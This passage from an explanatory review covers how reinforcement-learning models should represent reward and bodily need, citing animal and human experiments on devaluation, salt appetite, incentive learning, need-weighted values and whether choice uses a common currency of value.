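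The estimate has to last until signals arrive from the gut, which is hard to achieve. If the potential fades early, each small fall counts as a loss. In one of Dayan's simulations, this made the learned value rise quickly, dip for about 200 trials and then recover.

The equal dopamine response to sugar and sucralose in the ventral striatum fits the proposal, because both taste sweet and should therefore produce the same early signal. Other evidence fits less well. Animals keep preferring sweet solutions without calories, even though the total in the table is zero. The estimate also seems easier to revise down than up. Sickness after a meal can make an animal strongly dislike the taste, but learning that a food is nourishing changes "liking" much less than "wanting". Dayan knew of no experiment comparing the three foods directly.

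Dayan also considers a bolder version in which changes in a potential built in by evolution, such as an estimate of how long the animal will live, would replace reward entirely. Taken literally, this conflicts with the property that makes shaping safe. Without discounting, the changes over a whole life add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If expected lifetime is zero at death, every life that starts from the same state has the same total, and the animal has no reason to prefer a long one. Discounting removes the problem, as it did when reward was a fall in drive.

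### Given, computed or inferred

A modeller who studies only learning, while thirst stays roughly constant, can treat reward as given and assign a reward of 1 to each drop of juice. This assumption builds a dedicated reward channel into the model, so a good fit is not evidence that the animal has one.

If hunger, thirst or a memorised standard varies during the study, the model must compute reward from the senses and the internal state. The modeller should then distinguish reward from prediction error when comparing the model with the brain. A dopamine recording tests the prediction error, and can be used to test the reward only with an assumption about what the animal expected.

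Reward can also be modeled as something the learner infers, which suits cases where the evidence is unreliable or arrives in stages. Suppose sugar is worth 2 to an animal and sweetener is worth nothing. If a sweet-tasting drink has a 0.8 probability of containing sugar, the inferred reward on tasting it is 1.6. If the gut then detects no sugar and the probability falls to 0.1, the animal lowers its estimate by 1.4, to 0.2. On this view, the first signal is only evidence of what the drink is worth, so a researcher cannot treat that signal as a direct measure of what an animal or person values.

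To test whether reward is inferred, a researcher can hold taste and hunger constant and change only what the subject believes. Suppose two people drink the same sweet liquid, and a label persuades one of them that it contains sugar. If the reward is given, or computed from taste and hunger alone, it should be the same for both. If it is inferred, it should be higher for the person who believes the label. The prediction error can hide this difference, because the label also raises what that person expects. If the believer infers a reward of 1.6 and expected 1.6, the error is zero, just as it is for the other person if they infer 0.4 and expected 0.4. The researcher needs a measure that tracks the reward rather than the error, and has to estimate each person's belief in a separate task so that it can't be adjusted afterwards to fit the result.

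## Deciding whether one reward can replace another

Modellers who add food and water into one total assume that one can replace the other, and those who let each reward vanish once the animal has counted it assume that rewards can't be stored. The simplest way to test whether one reward can replace another is to give the animal a large meal.

### Feeding an animal its fill

An experimenter devalues a food by letting the animal eat all it wants of it. Suppose a rat has learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution, and then fills up on pellets. Rats then press less for the food they have just eaten, whereas they would lose interest in both levers equally if the two rewards were interchangeable. A model of their choices therefore has to keep track of which reward each lever brings.

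We learn much less from an experiment with a single lever. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* describes eight rats that pressed a lever for pellets, had a half-hour break and then went back to pressing. During the break the experimenters gave them pellets, ordinary chow or nothing. The rats pressed more slowly after eating either food, but not after a break without food. Because chow also slowed them, general fullness probably explains part of the pellets' effect, and the rats ate more calories when the meal was pellets. To tell whether the rats had tired of pellets in particular, the experimenters would have needed to offer a second reward alongside them.

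Animals can even develop an aversion to a food without eating it. *Neuroscience research reveals unexpected role of dopamine in reshaping reward memories* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which mice learned that a sound announced sweet food. The researchers then played the sound without the food and gave the mice a treatment that made them feel ill. After recovering, the mice reacted to the food as if it had made them sick, although they had never felt ill after eating it. When the team blocked the dopamine cells involved in recalling the food, the aversion did not develop. The sound must have brought the food itself to mind, because if the mice had only attached a single number to the sound, illness could have lowered that number without changing their reaction to the food.

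### A cue for salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tried the reverse of devaluation by testing whether a new bodily need could make rats want something they had only ever found disgusting.

Twelve rats each had a tube leading into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a pulse of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater ran through the tube. A lever on the opposite wall came out in the same way before a pulse of sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats did not have to press any of them. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away from the salt lever, sometimes staying right against the far wall, and nibbled at the sugar lever.

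Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. At the next test, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats went straight to the salt lever the first time it came out, sniffed and gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The sugar lever did not become more attractive, and the rats still ignored the third lever. After their salt levels recovered, the change partly reversed.

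A learner with one stored value per lever would have started this test with a negative value for the salt lever. Only a good experience of salt could have raised it, and the rats had not yet had one. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, an online essay, raises the possibility that the rats had once eaten slightly salty feed while mildly short of salt, and had generalised from that. The essay does not favour this explanation, and a faint memory seems unlikely to outweigh 50 recent mouthfuls of brine.

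The result also rules out a simple version of Berridge's theory, in which need multiplies the "wanting" that a cue triggers, because no positive multiplier turns −1 into +1. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) had used salt appetite to test a model in which the animal's current state adjusts a learned value. Robinson and Berridge use a form of this model that represents the state as a factor κ and adds its logarithm to the learned value. At κ = 1 the logarithm is 0, so the salt lever's value stays at −1. At κ = 7.4 the logarithm is 2, so the value rises to +1.

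But the same κ would also add 2 to the value of the sugar lever and of the lever that predicted nothing, and neither became more attractive. So κ has to apply to salt alone. A model with a separate κ for every kind of reward is close to one with a list of need weights.

In other rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the salt shortage together increased a marker of neural activity in several reward-related regions, including the nucleus accumbens. This doesn't show that dopamine there causes the attraction. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt according to need, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens didn't affect salt appetite. Blocking them did affect how much water the animals drank, so a modeller should not assume that every need acts through the same route.

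### When the animal has to taste first

A long series of lever-pressing experiments by Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and colleagues found that revaluation is not automatic, although it appears to be with salt. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to earn sugar solution with one action and food pellets with another. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewards. The rats preferred the action that had earned the drink only if they had previously had both rewards while thirsty.

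The effect also appears when the strength of a single need changes. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, gave 32 rats a flavoured drink, half of them while thirsty and half after drinking all the water they wanted. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Finally, the team tested them either thirsty or sated, when pressing the lever delivered nothing.

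| State when first given the drink | State at test | Presses at test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Sated | 40% |

Rats that had never tried the drink when sated pressed the lever at least as much when sated as when thirsty. Only rats that had already tried it when sated pressed less. When the lever began delivering the drink again, sated rats generally pressed less, relative to their training, than thirsty ones, so the drink had lost some of its value. In another experiment, with 36 rats, a lever and a chain earned different drinks. The sated rats reduced only the action that earned the drink they had previously tried when sated. A general link between the test chamber and drinking would have affected both actions equally.

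This process is called incentive learning. It is necessary for a lever that the rat presses but not for a lever that signals salt. Burton and Balleine (2022) explain this difference in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*. On their account, a cue connects directly with the brain states that hunger and thirst control, so a change in need alters the response at once. A deliberate action depends on a record of how good the outcome felt, which the animal can update only by eating or drinking. They argue that habits respond to changes in need directly, much as cues do.

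*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* puts more weight on delay. Salt entered the mouth the instant the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that presses for a drink has to walk to the dispenser and open its flap. The essay proposes that the brain makes both specific predictions, such as that salt is about to arrive, and a general prediction of how well things will turn out. Innate circuits can check the specific predictions against bodily need, but those predictions fade over a few seconds. The general prediction extends further into the future, but it reflects only past experience.

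A finding the essay takes from Balleine's early work fits this well. Rats trained when hungry and tested when full kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap to the food. They seem to have learned that they weren't hungry as they approached it. A later study found that prior tasting mattered only slightly for actions right beside the food and more for distant ones. This evidence suggests that a modeller should record how far each response is from the reward, whatever the type of response. It doesn't refute Burton and Balleine, who could treat opening the flap as approach to a cue.

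Salt does not seem to be the exception. In 1983 Dickinson and Nicholas gave rats both salty and plain water, one for pressing a lever and the other free. When the rats were later short of salt, they pressed more without having to taste it first, but they pressed just as much whether the lever had earned salty or plain water. Being in a place where they had drunk salty water apparently made them more active, without making them value the action that had produced it.

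The tasting can also be unnecessary when a reward's flavor is familiar. Rats given very dilute sugar water adjusted immediately to thirst, perhaps because it tasted like the ordinary water they had always drunk when thirsty.

When modeling a trained action, it is therefore safer to use the need weight the animal has experienced than the one implied by its current bodily state. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0.2 to a full one. The value of a cue just before the pellet should drop to 0.2 as soon as the rat is full. The value of a distant lever should stay at 1 until the rat has eaten a pellet while full, after which the rat can use the value that matches its current state. The standard satiety test gives the rat this experience by filling it up on pellets, so the test cannot show whether the change in need alone would have lowered the lever's value.

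### Hungry and thirsty at once

Devaluation removes one need and leaves the other. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman and colleagues (2023) instead let mice that were both hungry and thirsty choose freely between food and water that were equally far away.

Hungry and thirsty mice chose one reward for a stretch, then switched at unpredictable moments. Neither the homeostatic drive function nor random choice explains this pattern. The drive function makes the largest deficit dominate, so an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty should switch after almost every mouthful. If it chose by coin toss, its runs of the same choice would average two. Activity across the mice's brains reflected a persistent goal that predicted their coming choices, and the researchers modelled this goal as a state that drifts at random across a landscape shaped by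 the animal's needs. A modeller could also add a penalty for switching. In either case, need weights alone may predict how much an animal eats and drinks overall but get its next choice wrong.

Another way to measure substitution is to offer mixtures of rewards. Economists call a combination of goods a bundle and draw an indifference curve through all the bundles that an animal or person likes equally. If 1 ml of juice always makes up for 2 ml of water, the curve is a straight line and the two are perfect substitutes. If the animal needs more and more water to make up for each additional millilitre of juice it gives up, the curve bends towards the origin and the juice and water are imperfect substitutes.

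Juechems and Summerfield show that an animal's preference between bundles of rewards depends on how distance from the setpoint is measured. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of both food and water. One unit of each leaves deficits of 3 and 3, and two units of food leave deficits of 2 and 4. If distance is the sum of the deficits, both bundles leave the animal 6 from the setpoint and it is indifferent. With straight-line distance, the mixed bundle leaves it 4.2 away and the food leaves it 4.5 away, so it prefers the mixture. In support, they cite early conditioning experiments in which a cue for both food and water became more valuable than an equivalent cue for only one of them.

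Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz traced such curves in monkeys that chose between bundles of two liquids. *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves of Revealed Preference Theory* (2019) reports that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, responded similarly to different bundles on the same curve. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex during multicomponent economic choice* (2021) reports that the curves changed as the monkeys drank more, and that the neural signals changed with them, so the rate at which one liquid replaced the other depended on what the monkey had already drunk. Because both liquids quench thirst, these experiments are better evidence about tastes than about whether a drink can replace a meal.

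### One value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, offer a model that changes with need but stays close to ordinary RL. The animal learns a separate value for each kind of reward i, from a separate prediction error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

When it has to choose, it multiplies each value by the current need weight, mᵢ, and adds up the results:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

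This gives the same total as an ordinary model unless the weights change. Suppose a lever for water has a value of 1, a lever for food has a value of 0.5, and the animal has just drunk so much that water is worth nothing to it. An ordinary model stores one value per lever. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the water lever is 0.9ⁿ after n more drinks, so the animal still prefers it after six drinks, and its value takes 22 drinks to fall below 0.1. In the new model, the weight for water drops to zero and the animal switches to food at once.

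Salt works the same way. If the lever predicts one unit of salt, and salt normally has a weight of −1, the lever is worth −1. A salt shortage changes the weight to +1, so the lever becomes worth +1 before the rat has tasted anything. A rat that stored only a single value for the lever would need seven pleasant tastes to raise it above zero. *Neural Networks with Motivation* (Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues, 2019) had already described salt appetite with this change of sign. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the weight could be proportional to the body's setpoint for salt minus its current level, which would make the weight negative whenever the body has too much salt.

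Millidge and colleagues reproduce the salt experiment with the model by assuming that rats keep a permanent record of how much salt each cue predicts, and by scaling the model's values to match the rats' behaviour. They also compare the model with dopamine measurements from rats that had eaten their fill of either food or sugar. When the lever for the devalued reward came out, dopamine rose less than for the other lever, even on the first trial. A lower need weight explains this, but the team fitted the weights to the same data. Incentive learning explains the finding equally well, because the rats had just eaten the devalued reward.

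The most direct evidence for separate errors comes from 19 dopamine neurons, recorded while one monkey saw pictures that predicted juice or banana. Seven responded differently depending on the kind of reward, and most seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small.

They also had to revise the model to reflect the effect of need on learning. The revised model changes each value by αmᵢ²δᵢ, so an animal with a weight of 0.5 learns a quarter as fast as one with a weight of 1, and an animal with a weight of zero learns nothing. Rats with a weight of −1 for salt still learn at full speed, as they must for the model to fit the salt experiment.

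The model fits responses to cues better than it fits trained actions, because incentive learning is harder for it to explain. If the same weights govern lever pressing, all of Lopez and colleagues' sated rats should have slowed down immediately, but those that had never tried the drink when sated did not.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

The weights can change, but at any moment the model values a bundle by adding up the weighted amounts of each reward. Suppose an animal does best with five units each of food and water, and worse with ten units of either alone. If the weights are m₁ for food and m₂ for water, the balanced bundle is worth 5m₁ + 5m₂. This is more than the value of ten units of food only if m₂ is larger than m₁, and more than the value of ten units of water only if m₁ is larger than m₂. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions, so a linear model must rank food alone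 or water alone at least as high as the balanced bundle.

For small outcomes the error is slight, because need weights then approximate the slope of the drive function. With the exponents used earlier, an animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water would have weights of 2.9 and 7.0, while the drive function gave rewards of 1.9 and 5.6 for a whole unit. For amounts much smaller than a unit, the weights would be much closer to the drive function's reward per unit. If the animal updates its weights after every mouthful, it can also keep its diet balanced without valuing a balanced bundle. Need weights become a problem when the animal has to commit in advance, for instance to a valley with plenty of food and no water.

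A further limit, which Millidge and colleagues do not emphasise, is that each stored value depends on how the animal was behaving when it learned it. Suppose a corridor has food to the left and water to the right. A rat that has always been hungry and has always turned left learns that the corridor leads to food and never to water. When the rat becomes thirsty, the weights change at once, but the corridor's value for water is still zero. The weighted sum gives the value of behaving as before with new needs, which may be far below the value of the best new plan. The agent in their example of learned values had explored at random, which avoids much of the problem.

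A related method, the successor representation, stores how often each place leads to every other place. It can then calculate values for any set of rewards, including those for needs that nobody listed in advance, but it takes more memory than Millidge and colleagues' model. In a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, the successor representation stores 1,296 numbers and their model stores 108. In their simulations, the two performed about equally well after the rewarding object changed.

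### Rewards that an animal keeps

Need weights describe what the animal lacks now. The animal's store also determines which risks are worth taking. The small bird at dusk, for example, needs 10 units of energy to survive the night. One site yields 3 units for certain, and the other yields 6 or nothing with even odds. The table gives the chance of survival for each first choice, assuming the bird makes the best choices it can afterwards.

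| Energy now | Trips left before dark | Safe site first | Risky site first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 75% |

The best choice depends on the bird's reserves and the time left. A bird with 4 units should play safe if it has two trips left and gamble if it has one. Behavioural ecologists call this the energy-budget rule: an animal should prefer the steady supply if it will be enough, and the variable one otherwise.

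Thomas Caraco tested the rule in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos* (1981) by giving juncos, small North American birds, a choice between constant and variable numbers of seeds. The birds tended to avoid variability when they could expect to meet their energy needs and to prefer it when they could not. The study became a textbook case, but later work gave the rule much less support. Kacelnik and Bateson's review *Risky Theories* (1996) found that animals usually avoid variable amounts of food and prefer variable delays, a more regular pattern that does not depend on their energy reserves. In *Triumphs and Trials of the Risk Paradigm* (2013), Kacelnik and El Mouden concluded that the evidence for the rule was weak.

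The survival calculations in the table are still correct, but the reviews cast doubt on how often animals follow the rule. A modeller therefore shouldn't build it in merely because it would be sensible. A bird that takes risks when short of energy supports the rule only if the same bird avoids them when well fed.

### Lions, elephants and money

Experimenters can control people's holdings more closely. In *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (2019), Juechems and colleagues had participants run virtual zoos. On each trial, participants chose between offers of lions and elephants, and the chosen animals stayed in the zoo. Pay depended on the number of animals of the scarcer species, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2. Adding three lions would raise that to 5, while adding ten elephants would leave it at 2.

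In this task, neither species can substitute for the other, and both can be stored. Participants took both facts into account. Whether they added to the scarcer species depended about equally on how unbalanced the zoo was and how many animals each offer contained. This makes sense because a large surplus of one species may become useful if the zoo stays open long enough for the other to catch up.

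In brain scans, a signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobe, reflected how far each choice restored the balance and did not depend on the total number of animals. A nearby region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, tracked the imbalance. But the experiment paid people to keep the zoo balanced and converted both species into money, so it shows that people can track two stores when they are paid to, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

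A gambling experiment that Juechems and Summerfield describe provides evidence that the brain keeps a record of accumulated winnings. Each gamble was independent, so participants could maximise their winnings without remembering what they had won so far. Nobody showed them the total or asked them to work it out, yet activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex tracked it. The result is not evidence that this record changed anyone's choices.

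Outside the laboratory, the best-known case is the taxi driver with an income target. *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) found that drivers tended to stop earlier on days when they earned more per hour. Juechems and Summerfield take this as evidence of a setpoint for wealth. Such a target reduces what drivers earn for the same total hours. A driver who wants $200 a day works eight hours at $25 an hour and five hours at $40, earning $400 in 13 hours. Splitting those 13 hours equally between the two days would earn $422.50, and working eight hours on the higher-paying day and five on the other would earn $445.

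Errors in recorded hours can distort the results, because researchers calculate the hourly wage by dividing income by hours. If a record overstates the hours, the day looks both long and badly paid. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' wages on the same day. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Henry Farber examined whether drivers stopped after each fare, and found that the decision depended mainly on how long they had been working, with little clear effect of how much they had earned. A 2008 analysis allowed for income targets but found that each driver's target would have to vary considerably from day to day. Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015) used records of trips across New York from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more.

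The later evidence is better, and it counts against the idea that drivers generally work to a fixed daily income target, though some may. Even though money is in principle storable and substitutable, people can divide it into separate budgets, a habit known as mental accounting. The modeller therefore has to find out over what period and for which purposes a person treats money as a single store.

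### Putting holdings into the state

None of these cases requires a new kind of RL. The remedy for the bird was to put its energy, h, into the state, and the number of trips left has to go in as well. Energy changes by the rule

h′ = h + food gained − energy used

and reward is 1 for surviving the night and 0 otherwise. The value of each state is then just the chance of survival in the table, and an ordinary learner can find the best plan. The same method works for the zoo, with the two animal counts and the number of trials left in the state. It also removes the limit on weighted sums, because the learner can assign any value to any combination of food and water.

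Including needs in the state multiplies the number of situations the animal has to learn about. With 36 locations and ten levels for each of four needs, there are 36 × 10⁴, or 360,000, states. Storing a separate value for each of four kinds of reward at each location takes only 144 numbers. Millidge and colleagues add that a learner that includes needs in the state has no prior knowledge of how need affects value. A rat that has never been short of salt has no experience of states in which salt is good, so it may not approach the lever the first time it needs salt.

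Neural networks reduce the amount of learning needed because they can generalise between similar states. Shuvaev and colleagues trained one to move between four rooms that supplied water, food, sleep and work. Each need grew by 1 at every step, up to a ceiling. Entering the matching room earned a reward equal to the need and reset the need to zero. An agent that stays in one room earns an average of 0.5 per step, and one that steps back and forth between two rooms earns 1. Touring all four, with three steps in each, earns 3.3 if the ceiling is high but 0.67 if the ceiling is 1.

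The team ran 41 simulations with different ceilings. Networks that received the four needs as inputs learned to tour the rooms when the ceiling was high and to alternate between two when it was low. Without those inputs, only one of the 41 networks learned the tour, although it was the best strategy in three quarters of the simulations. The rewards were the same in both cases, but the networks without the inputs lacked the information that explained why the same room gave a reward of 9 on one visit and 1 on another.

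Adding variables to the state also gives the modeller more freedom to explain choices after the fact. The modeller can say that a bird gambled because its reserves were low, or that a driver went home early because that day's target was low. Researchers can estimate the bird's reserves by weighing it before it chooses. For the driver, they need evidence of the target other than the quitting time it is supposed to explain, such as a figure the driver names at the start of the shift.

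## Deciding whether choice needs a single scale of value

A model with need weights keeps food and water separate while the animal learns, but when the animal chooses, the model reduces each option to one number and picks the option with the larger number. Most neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, think brains do this too, and call the single scale of value a common currency. Their critics think people and animals often choose without one.

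### The case for a common currency

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defines a common currency as a single continuous scale for comparing unlike options. The scale has to show how much better one option is than another, so a ranking does not qualify.

The best-known evidence for a single scale of value comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. If a monkey likes one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple juice, a neuron that tracks value should respond equally to both offers, and some neurons did. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, such experiments have revealed three groups of cells. One tracks the value of a particular offer,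 another the value of the chosen offer, and the third which juice the monkey chose. The region therefore represents both the inputs to the decision and its result. The experiments with bundles of liquids also support a single scale, since neurons responded similarly to mixtures that a monkey liked equally.

In people, activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of food, money, consumer goods, attractive faces and moral outcomes. Sripada adds that this activity predicts the rates at which people trade one of these goods for another.

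Another argument for a common scale is that it leaves the animal less to store and update. An animal that stored a separate exchange rate for every pair of goods would need 45 rates for 10 goods and 4,950 for 100. With a common scale, it would need only one value per good. If one of the 10 goods turned out to be worthless, the animal would have to correct one value instead of nine rates.

The argument assumes that the animal trades consistently. If a fig is worth two nuts and a nut is worth three berries, a fig must be worth six berries. An animal whose trades are all consistent behaves as if it had a single scale of value, but it need not consult one every time it chooses.

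### Choosing by rules of thumb

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that people have many ways of choosing that don't involve an overall value. People can choose between an orange and a car without working out what each is worth. Someone choosing between two flats can use a rule of thumb, or heuristic, to compare them one attribute at a time. Under the "priority heuristic", they start with the most important attribute, such as rent. If the rents differ enough, they take the cheaper flat. Otherwise, they compare the next attribute, such as size.

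Suppose someone choosing between two flats takes the cheaper one if the rents differ by more than $200, and the larger one otherwise. This rule needs no exchange rate between money and floor space, and it can produce choices that no fixed scale of value can. If flat A costs $900 and has 40 square metres, B costs $1,050 and has 50, and C costs $1,200 and has 60, this person prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C.

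Hayden and Niv also cite honeybees, whose possible nest sites differ in about 20 ways. Each scout roughly checks three or four of these, then recruits other bees according to how good the site seemed. Although no bee works out a site's full value, each scout turns several attributes into one signal of quality, so the swarm seems closer to using a crude common scale than to doing without one.

Even perfectly consistent choices do not prove that the chooser uses a single scale of value. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) describes a heuristic that leads to the same choices as maximizing expected value. Suppose one gamble offers an 80 per cent chance of $3 and another a 40 per cent chance of $5. Their expected values are $2.40 and $2.00, but a chooser using the heuristic never calculates them. The chooser instead divides the difference on each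 attribute by the average, which gives 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for probability and 2/4 = 0.5 for the prize. Probability differs more, so the chooser takes the gamble with the higher probability, which also has the higher expected value.

This is no coincidence. Let the two probabilities be P + p and P − p, and the two prizes R + r and R − r. The first gamble has the higher expected value when

(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r)

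which simplifies to p/P > −r/R. When each gamble is better on one attribute, the one that wins on the attribute with the larger relative difference therefore also has the higher expected value.

A neuron that followed the heuristic, comparing only one attribute on each trial, could also mislead neuroscientists by appearing to track overall value. In Piantadosi and Hayden's simulation with random gambles, the difference on the deciding attribute had a correlation of 0.83 with the difference in expected value. Piantadosi and Hayden do not think people generally use this exact heuristic, and their proof covers only choices between two options.

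Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary on *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, objected that the heuristic fails for different kinds of goods. One probability can be larger than another, but apple flavour is not larger or smaller than orange flavour, so the monkey can't calculate a difference until it has decided how much it likes each. Piantadosi and Hayden could assume that the monkey scores each flavour and multiplies the score by the amount. The heuristic would then work, but the flavour score would already be a subjective value.

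Padoa-Schioppa's other counter-example is a lottery ticket that costs C and pays R with probability P, so it is worth PR − C. Suppose one ticket has a 50 per cent chance of winning and costs $3, while another has a 40 per cent chance and costs $1. If both prizes are $10, the tickets are worth $2 and $3, and the second is better. If both prizes are $30, they are worth $12 and $11, and the first is better. A rule that scores the differences on each attribute separately and adds them up can't produce this switch, because the difference in prize is zero both times. Experimenters could use such tickets to test whether people calculate PR − C, though the example itself does not show that they do.

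Comparing options attribute by attribute may still require a common scale. When there are more than two attributes, Piantadosi and Hayden's general method adds up the differences and checks whether the total is above zero. To add a difference in sweetness to a difference in delay, the brain has to express both in the same units, even if it never computes a total value for either option.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

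A learner can also acquire tendencies to act without storing the value of any action. Policy gradient methods, a family of RL algorithms, do this by giving each action a a weight θₐ, which sets how likely the agent is to take it:

p(a) = e^θₐ / Σ_b e^θ_b

After an action earns a reward r, a simple version changes the weights according to how far r exceeds the recent average, r̄:

θₐ ← θₐ + α(r − r̄)(1 − p(a)) for the action taken

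θ_b ← θ_b − α(r − r̄)p(b) for each of the others

Sripada illustrates the idea with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player starts with a weight of 0 for each action, counts a win as 1 and has an average reward of 0 and a learning rate of 0.3. If the player wins with rock, its weight rises to 0.2 and the other two fall to −0.1, so the probability of playing rock rises from 33 to 40 per cent. The best policy against a skilled opponent is to play each action a third of the time. These probabilities are not values, because every action has an expected reward of 0 against an opponent who also mixes evenly, which gives the player no reason to mix.

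In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner of this kind may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The third and fourth actions are equally good but have different weights, and the same weights would work just as well if the best two actions earned 30 drops each. Their main candidate for how the brain learns to choose is a related method, actor-critic. The critic learns how good a situation is overall, and its prediction errors train the actor's tendencies to take particular actions. Neither part stores a value for each option.

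In one experiment they cite, people learned which of two options was more likely to win and, separately, which of two others was less likely to lose. Suppose the expected rewards were 0.75 and 0.25 in the winning pair, and −0.25 and −0.75 in the losing pair. When the experimenters mixed the pairs, people tended to choose the option worth −0.25 over the one worth 0.25, as they would if they had learned to pick the first and avoid the second. Hayden and Niv write that value learning cannot explain this, but that is true only if the learned values are absolute. If people subtract each pair's average (0.5 or −0.5), the option worth −0.25 scores 0.25 and the option worth 0.25 scores −0.25, so they would choose the worse option.

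Learned tendencies alone cannot explain how rats choose, because rats that have eaten their fill of one food press less for it even when the levers deliver nothing. A stored tendency to press would not change until pressing had produced a disappointing result.

### What the orbitofrontal cortex contributes

Hayden and Niv also doubt that orbitofrontal neurons supply the values compared in a choice. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Such a response looks like the result of a comparison rather than an input to one. Some later studies found responses that varied less with the alternative, and *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* treats independence from the alternatives as a basic property of these cells, but Hayden and Niv think most findings show that the responses do depend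 on the alternatives.

In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) gave two monkeys choices between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of delivery, with each attribute shown as a separate bar on the screen. Of 322 neurons, only about 10 per cent at any time tracked both attributes of the chosen drink as a value signal should, while 20 to 30 per cent tracked a single attribute. When a monkey looked at the sweetness bar of one drink, neurons tended to fire more if that drink was sweeter and less if the other one was.

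Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, takes this as evidence that the brain compares attributes before it evaluates options, but concedes that some unidentified step must then settle the choice. That step could easily use a common scale. The monkeys' choices fitted a weighted sum of sweetness and probability, so the brain must trade one against the other somewhere. Perkins and Rich also leave open how animals choose between options that share no attributes.

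If the orbitofrontal cortex computes the common currency, silencing it should disrupt choice. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between different numbers of flavoured pellets on touchscreens. They measured each rat's indifference point, the ratio at which it had no preference between two flavours. On half the trials in the test sessions, they used light to silence the medial part of the region until the rat had chosen.

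The average indifference point was about 1.65 pellets to one with or without silencing, and the test would have detected a change of roughly a tenth. Silencing did not make the choices more erratic, and the exchange rates remained consistent with one another. The silencing did work, since it made the same rats give up sooner when each successive pellet required more lever presses. The team had earlier silenced the lateral part of the region, and that did not affect these choices either.

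These results count against the orbitofrontal cortex as the only place where the brain computes value, but not against a common scale, because the rats' exchange rates were consistent, as we would expect if they used one. However, the rats were also highly trained and may have learned what to do for each display, which would favour Hayden and Niv.

Other experiments conflict with Gardner and colleagues' results. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) silenced the lateral orbital area while mice chose between juices, and both the relative values and the choices became erratic. In monkeys, weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the comparison of values without changing the values themselves. The experiments differed in species, task and amount of training, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

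Several other regions carry value signals. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the striatum and part of the thalamus, and reports that interfering with each also affects decisions. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, ask what happens when such signals conflict. Unless the signals always rank the options in the same order, the brain needs some way to decide which one to follow.

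### Moving the currency

Sripada accepts much of the critics' evidence but argues that they looked for a common currency only in how animals choose, when it may operate in how they learn. In a policy gradient method, the total reward determines how much each tendency changes, so rewards from food and safety have to be on one scale even if the agent never uses that scale when it acts.

Recordings from rats fit this idea. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) had rats choose between two ports. Chance then determined which of two other ports might give water, so the rats learned the value of the water ports but chose between the first two. Of 477 recorded units, each a neuron or a small cluster of neurons, 36 per cent tracked the value of the water port the rat had reached, and only 7 per cent tracked the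 difference in value between the ports it could choose. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex when the outcome arrived made later choices worse, but silencing it just before and during the choice had no clear effect.

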